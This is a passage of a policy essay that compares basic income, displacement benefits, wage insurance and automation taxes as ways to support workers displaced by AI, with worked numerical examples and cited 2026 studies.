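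Donors funded the American and German trials, and oil wealth funded Alaska's dividend, so none of them shows the effect of new taxes. Suppose a government raised the tax on Ana's wages from 10% to 40% to help pay for her unconditional $1,200 a month. Taking the full-time job at $2,000 would then raise her income by $1,200 instead of $1,800. A basic income funded by wage taxes would therefore reduce work more than the trials suggest.

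Wage taxes would also raise less if AI replaced many workers. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) describes this problem for Britain, where displaced workers would need benefits as the income-tax base shrank. The simulation suggests that the government could afford this support only if it taxed the profits from automation.

The choice of tax would also determine the effect on inequality. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that equal payments do not change the gaps between people's incomes. If one person has an income of $100,000 and another has none, their incomes are still $100,000 apart after each receives $12,000. A tax on AI profits or other capital income could narrow the gap without making work less financially rewarding.

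A tax on automation could also slow the loss of jobs, which a basic income alone might not. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models an economy in which firms automate too much because each bears only part of the fall in spending its layoffs cause. A basic income gives people more to live on but does not change firms' incentive to automate.

### Former salaries and attitudes to work

The payments raised most trial participants' incomes above what they were used to. A displaced office worker who had earned $6,000 a month and now received $1,000 would have lost five-sixths of her income, and might still have a mortgage based on her old salary. She would probably be less satisfied with her life than the participants were, but the payment may help her more than it helped them, because without it she might have no income at all. She would have a strong reason to take any well-paid job she could find,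 so the payment would be unlikely to make her stop looking.

Attitudes to work might change if millions of people lost their jobs. Unemployment does less harm to people whose partners are also out of work, which suggests that the shame of being unemployed might fade as unemployment became common. However, Turn2us found no sign of this in British areas with more claimants. If the shame did fade, people might be happier without a job but also more willing to leave one, and the trials would understate both effects. But attitudes may change slowly, or only when people whose opinions matter to the claimant are also out of work.

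### If most people still have jobs

AI might displace one worker in ten rather than most workers. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, the same technology can lead to either outcome, depending on whether new tasks appear as fast as AI takes over old ones. If one in ten lost their jobs, many of the trials' findings would still hold, because most people would face the same choices as the participants did.

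Work incentives would still matter if jobs became scarce, because the work people gave up would often be valuable and hard to replace. If a basic income led a nurse and a data-entry clerk to quit, hundreds of displaced office workers might apply for the clerk's job, but few could do the nurse's without years of training. A country could have too many applicants in some occupations and too few in others, so work-search requirements would make sense for some people and be pointless for others, even in the same town.

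Stigma would probably remain too. Most people would still have jobs and pay taxes, and some would suspect that claimants could find work if they tried. A payment only for displaced workers could cause the same resentment as the Ontario pilot, especially among low-paid workers who earned little more than the benefit.

### The case for ignoring the trials

A sceptic could argue that the trials are almost useless as a guide to mass displacement. They measure whether people choose to work less when they have more money, but someone who cannot find a job doesn't have that choice. They also leave wages, prices, taxes and social norms as they were, but mass displacement could change all four.

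More trials of the same kind would not solve this problem. The Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* (2026) counts more than 250 American pilots over the past decade. *Basic income experiments in OECD countries* (Chrisp, Smyth and colleagues, 2022) reviews 38 experiments, most of which paid small numbers of low-income households, scattered across large areas, for about two years. It identifies gaps in the research on people who are neither poor nor on benefits, on longer payments, and on payments to everyone in a community. A national basic income for displaced workers would involve all three.

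This argument is persuasive about employment. The 4.1-point fall in the OpenResearch trial is not a sound estimate for an economy with few vacancies. But a fall of that size would also matter less there, because employers could replace most of the people who left and many of the lost hours would be worth less.

The objection that jobs might become scarce is much weaker when applied to the findings about hardship and administration. People like Maya, who find forms exhausting, would still struggle with them if jobs disappeared, and claimants would still fear losing their only income at the next assessment. Some of the research also involved people with very little chance of an ordinary job, such as Werner in Marienthal and the refugees in Bangladesh.

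The Kenyan trial continued through a sudden economic slump. Recipients lost the extra income from their new businesses but kept receiving the payments. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2020) found in *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic* that recipients were less likely than others to go hungry or be depressed, although the differences were modest.

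## Four designs for supporting displaced workers

Governments would have to choose a form of support before anyone could test it in an economy with mass displacement. Four designs cover most of the options:

- A search benefit is means-tested, and recipients must look for work.
- A displacement benefit pays people whom officials certify as having lost work to AI, much as disability insurance pays people whom officials find unable to work.
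- A basic income pays every adult the same amount.
- A basic income with extra support adds a supplement for the extra costs of disability, voluntary help with finding a job, and a public job for anyone who wants one.

### Paying only a recognisable group

The economist George Akerlof used the word "tagging" for identifying groups that are needy on average, by characteristics such as age or employment status, and treating them differently from everyone else. According to *The economics of “tagging” as applied to the optimal income tax* (2009), tagging lets a government make relatively high payments while keeping marginal tax rates (the share of an extra dollar of earnings that a person loses) relatively low.

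Suppose a country has 100 million adults. AI has displaced 20 million of them, and the other 80 million earn $50,000 a year each. Paying only the displaced $12,000 a year each costs $240 billion a year, which a 6% tax on wages would cover. Paying every adult the same amount costs $1.2 trillion and would require a 30% tax.

A worker ends up $3,000 worse off either way, because under the basic income she pays $15,000 in tax and gets $12,000 back. The $1.2 trillion therefore greatly overstates the burden on taxpayers. But if she earns an extra $1,000, the basic income's tax takes $300 of it instead of $60, so she has less reason to earn it.

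Tagging works best when people cannot change the characteristic that qualifies them, such as their age. Displaced workers can stop being displaced by taking a job. If the benefit ended then, it would discourage work in the same way as the cut-off that took most of Ana's gain from a full-time job. A government could instead pay for a fixed period whether or not the person found work, but some of the money would go to people who no longer needed it.

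### When the test makes mistakes

Officials also have to identify who has been displaced. Suppose their test rejects 20% of displaced people and accepts 5% of everyone else. These rates are invented, but real tests also make many mistakes, as the successful disability appeals in Ontario show.

| | 20 million displaced | 60 million displaced |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced people who get the benefit | 16 million | 48 million |
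| Displaced people who miss out | 4 million | 12 million |
| Other people who get the benefit | 4 million | 2 million |
| Cost of the displacement benefit | $240 billion | $600 billion |
| Cost of a basic income, before tax recovery | $1.2 trillion | $1.2 trillion |

If 20 million people were displaced, the benefit would cost exactly what it would with a perfect test, because the money wrongly paid would equal the money wrongly withheld. The budget would look right even though 4 million displaced people got nothing and $48 billion a year went to people who still had their jobs or had lost them for other reasons.

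If a stricter test wrongly rejected 35% of displaced people but wrongly accepted only 2% of others, the cost would fall by about $65 billion. More than half of that saving would come from another 3 million displaced people losing the payment.

Tagging saves less as displacement spreads. The displacement benefit costs a fifth as much as the basic income when 20 million people are displaced, but half as much when 60 million are, and three times as many people miss out on it. But a basic income also becomes harder to fund. If only 40 million people were earning wages, at $50,000 each, the basic income would take 60% of all wages, so the government would need to tax something other than wages.

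### Proving that AI took a job

The error rates would depend on the evidence, and employers hold most of it. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies that give notice of mass layoffs whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. More than 160 companies filed notices in a little over a year, and none ticked the box (National Law Review, *New York WARN Act*, 2026). *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that employers nationally blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts between January and November 2026, or 21% of all announced cuts. AI may have played no part in the New York layoffs, but employers also had no definition to apply and may have thought the question was optional.

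A small change in how a law defines an AI layoff can greatly change how many workers it covers. California's new law on AI layoffs takes effect in July 2027. A June draft described by Thomson Reuters (2026) covered only layoffs of 50 or more workers "caused in whole" by AI or other automation. The version published by CalMatters covers layoffs caused "in whole or in substantial part". Suppose a publisher lays off 60 writers after buying an AI system and losing its biggest client. All 60 could be covered under the wider wording, but probably none would be under the draft.

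These rules only require employers to give information. If a certificate that AI caused a layoff were worth $12,000 a year to each worker, an employer could blame AI to make the layoff easier on its workers. If employers had to pay towards the benefit, they would have a reason to deny that AI was involved.

The US Trade Adjustment Assistance programme, which stopped accepting new petitions in July 2022, helped workers who lost their jobs because of international trade. Once the Department of Labor had certified that trade caused a layoff, the affected workers qualified as a group, so they didn't each have to prove the cause. A similar system could work for large AI layoffs. Useful evidence would include records showing that software took over particular tasks, that output held up with fewer staff, and that the company did not rehire. One New York bill would require employers to list the tasks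 they were automating and name the supplier of the AI system.

Group certification would still miss many people. A freelance illustrator whose clients switch to an image generator has no layoff notice, and neither does a graduate who can't find a first job. A worker might also lose her job because a more automated competitor took her employer's customers. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI.

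Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, has proposed an "AI dividend" that would avoid this problem because nobody would have to certify individual job losses. It would be a direct payment that starts only if AI displaces many workers, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). Citizens Union's *AI Is Moving Fast* lists possible triggers, such as a sustained fall in the share of people working or looking for work, or rapid AI-driven productivity growth without matching job growth. But people displaced before the trigger would get nothing from the dividend, and the American system of extended unemployment benefits shows that poorly chosen triggers can fail.

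### Expected effects of the four designs

Each expectation in the table comes from the cases named in brackets.

| Design | Work | Wellbeing | Stigma | Take-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search benefit | Little gain from the duties if jobs are scarce (French counselling trial) | Worse for some people with health problems (British interviews) | High (British surveys) | Low (Arkansas, Virginia) |
| Displacement benefit | Possibly a large fall among borderline cases (US disability insurance) | Less hardship after an award, but fear of reassessment (US disability insurance, Britain) | Lower if the public accepts that AI was to blame (European surveys) | Misses people without proof (Ontario's disability programme) |
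| Basic income | A small fall (OpenResearch) | Better, but the gain may fade (Germany, OpenResearch) | Lower, though people may still feel they should work (British surveys, German retirees) | Almost complete (Alaska) |
| Basic income with extra support | A small fall, partly offset by public jobs (OpenResearch, Marienthal) | Better for people who want work (refugee camps, Marienthal) | Low for the basic payment, higher for the supplement (Ontario) | Almost complete for the basic payment, lower for the supplement (Canada Disability Benefit) |

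The search benefit would be cheap partly because many people would not claim it. At typical American take-up rates of 40% to 80%, between 4 million and 12 million of the 20 million displaced people would not receive it, even if all of them qualified. Many would not qualify if the means test counted a partner's wages. Requiring claimants to look for work would be more useful while vacancies were plentiful, as they were in the Swiss canton of Bern.

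A displacement benefit need not reduce work as much as disability insurance does, because most recipients would be in better health. It could also let people take jobs while they waited for a decision and keep the payment for a while afterwards.

The expectation for basic income is based mainly on the OpenResearch trial, in which employment fell by 4.1 percentage points. Among 100 million adults, the same fall would leave about 4 million fewer people in work, though displaced workers could fill some of the vacant jobs. Higher taxes on wages could make the fall larger. The evidence on wellbeing is less certain because most of the German recipients who benefited for years had jobs and could save.

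The fourth design has the best prospects for wellbeing, but nobody has tested its parts together. In Marienthal nobody refused the job offer, but the alternative was unemployment benefit, which has conditions. Fewer people might want a public job if they already had $1,000 a month.

The extra support would add $160 billion to the $1.2 trillion if 10 million people received a $6,000 supplement and 5 million took public jobs at $20,000 a year, before counting the value of the work done in those jobs. Finding 5 million useful jobs would be much harder than finding a few dozen in one Austrian town. Anthropic (2026) suggests paying for more work in areas with persistent staff shortages, such as teaching and health care.

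### Wage insurance and displacement insurance

Wage insurance could come before a basic income or a displacement benefit, while most displaced workers could still find jobs, though at lower pay. Trade Adjustment Assistance offered it to workers aged 50 or over, who could receive up to half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. At that rate, a paralegal who had earned $5,000 a month and took a job at $3,000 could get up to $1,000 a month in wage insurance.

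In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) compared workers displaced just after turning 50 with slightly younger ones, who could get training and longer unemployment benefits but not wage insurance. In their summary for Liberty Street Economics, *Wage Insurance* (2024), they report that eligibility raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points in the first two years. The effect faded to zero after four years, but by then eligible workers had earned over $18,000 more, mostly because they had returned to work sooner. Extra taxes and lower spending on unemployment benefits covered the programme's cost.

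These results are impressive, but they may not hold in a larger programme. Employers might offer lower wages if they knew the government would make up part of the difference. If jobs were scarce, insured workers might also get jobs that would otherwise have gone to other applicants, as happened with job counselling in France. Anthropic describes the evidence on wage insurance from Canada and Germany as less encouraging. Wage insurance also gives nothing to people who cannot find a job.

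Displacement insurance would cover people who remain out of work. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025) proposes a compulsory scheme that would also cover freelancers and gig workers. How much people received, and for how long, would depend on their past earnings, their chances of finding work and how much retraining they needed. Companies that used more AI would pay more into the fund. This would bring in more money as automation spread, when ordinary payroll contributions might be shrinking, but it could discourage small firms from adopting useful technology. Officials would still have to decide who had lost work to AI.

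Insurance tied to past pay suits people who need time to adjust, such as an office worker whose mortgage was based on her old salary. But if displacement lasts for years, it becomes harder to justify paying a former lawyer several times as much as a former cashier when neither can find work. Anthropic therefore suggests that benefits gradually converge on a common floor, which could lead into a basic income. It also warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could do harm in a permanent one by tying income more closely to having a job.

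### Whether support changes firms' decisions to automate

The form of support could also affect how many people lose their jobs. *The AI Layoff Trap* models competing firms that sell to the same workers they lay off. Suppose there are seven firms, and a task costs $100 when a worker does it but $30 when AI does, so a firm saves $70 by automating it. The displaced worker replaces 30% of her lost wages through benefits or another job, which leaves her with $70 less income. She would have spent half of that $70 on the seven firms' products, so together they lose $35 in sales, but the firm that laid her off loses only $5.

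Fitting AI into the business also costs money. In the example, this cost rises steadily from nothing for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest. A firm keeps automating as long as:

cost saving − its own lost sales > cost of fitting in the AI

The left side is $70 − $5 = $65, so each firm automates 65% of its tasks. If the firms could agree to maximise their combined profits, they would count the whole $35 of lost sales and stop at 35%. A voluntary agreement would not hold, because each firm would gain by automating more.

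A basic income does not change this calculation. The worker receives it whether or not she has a job, so being laid off still costs her $70 and the firms $35. Support that goes only to displaced workers reduces both losses. If benefits and new jobs replaced 80% of her lost wages, the firms would lose only $10 in sales. Each firm would then automate about 69% of its tasks, slightly more than before, while the best level for all of them together would be 60%. The excess would still shrink from 30 percentage points to about 9, because each layoff would reduce other firms' sales by less.

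This is an argument for displacement benefits and wage insurance, and public jobs could help in the same way by replacing lost wages. But in the model, only a tax on automation removes the excess automation completely. In this example the tax would be $30 per task, which equals the sales the other six firms lose from each layoff. The tax could also help pay for a basic income while giving firms a reason to automate less.

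The model is theoretical, and its basic version assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the firms' products. The excess persists when owners spend some of their profits this way, but nobody has measured its size in a real economy. According to the paper, the result does not apply to every possible basic income.

### Keeping the payment in line with the economy

A payment that is adequate today could become trivial if AI made the economy grow quickly. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* therefore suggests linking a basic income to total output or to capital. Suppose output is $120,000 per adult and the payment is 10% of that, or $12,000. If output grew by 10% a year for ten years, it would reach about $311,000 per adult. A fixed payment would then be less than 4% of output, while one linked to output would be about $31,000.

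Linking the payment to capital income would raise it faster if a larger share of the economy's income went to the owners of machines and software. If capital's share of output doubled from 40% to 80% over those ten years, the payment would reach about $62,000. But capital income can fall sharply in a slump, when people may need support most. A government could protect recipients by guaranteeing that the payment always rose at least as fast as prices.

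Indexation would also need political protection, because owners of capital would have a reason to lobby for slower increases. Britain has already frozen its lower health payment for new claimants until 2029/30.

### The objection that cash leaves power where it is

Some critics think the debate about payments overlooks who controls the technology. Liu, in *Beyond Redistribution*, argues that technology leaders who promote basic income present displacement as inevitable, although it results from executives' choices. The public then pays to support displaced workers, while those executives keep control of the technology. Liu warns that firms might automate more aggressively if they knew the government would support the people they laid off. She wants stronger unions, employee ownership and more say for workers over new technology, although she accepts that a basic income would help people who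 had lost their income.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* supports part of this objection. It measures wealth inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. With no government intervention, the coefficient settles at about 0.63. A basic income funded by income tax lowers it only to 0.58, while a wealth tax lowers it to about 0.15. The wealth tax figure is probably too optimistic, because the simulation lets the state take over shares without affecting their price.

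The main reply is that displaced workers need money immediately. Anthropic wants to give Americans investment accounts that could hold shares in AI companies, but concedes that these would grow too slowly to make up for permanent job losses in the near future. Taxing capital income and dividing the revenue equally could also spread income about as evenly as sharing out the capital itself, according to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. But owners could avoid the tax by moving their capital abroad or hiding it. Shared ownership would avoid some of these problems, as long as people could not sell their shares. Otherwise, those who most needed cash might sell first, and ownership would become concentrated again.

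Cash may also give people some power of their own, since someone with a secure income can refuse a bad job. German recipients felt more in control of their lives, but neither they nor the Americans clearly moved into better jobs. If AI makes most workers unnecessary, refusing to work puts little pressure on an employer.

The reply therefore answers the objection about income better than the one about control. But many ownership schemes have the same weakness. If a public fund held shares in AI companies and paid everyone a dividend, managers would still decide which jobs to automate unless the fund used its votes to influence their decisions.
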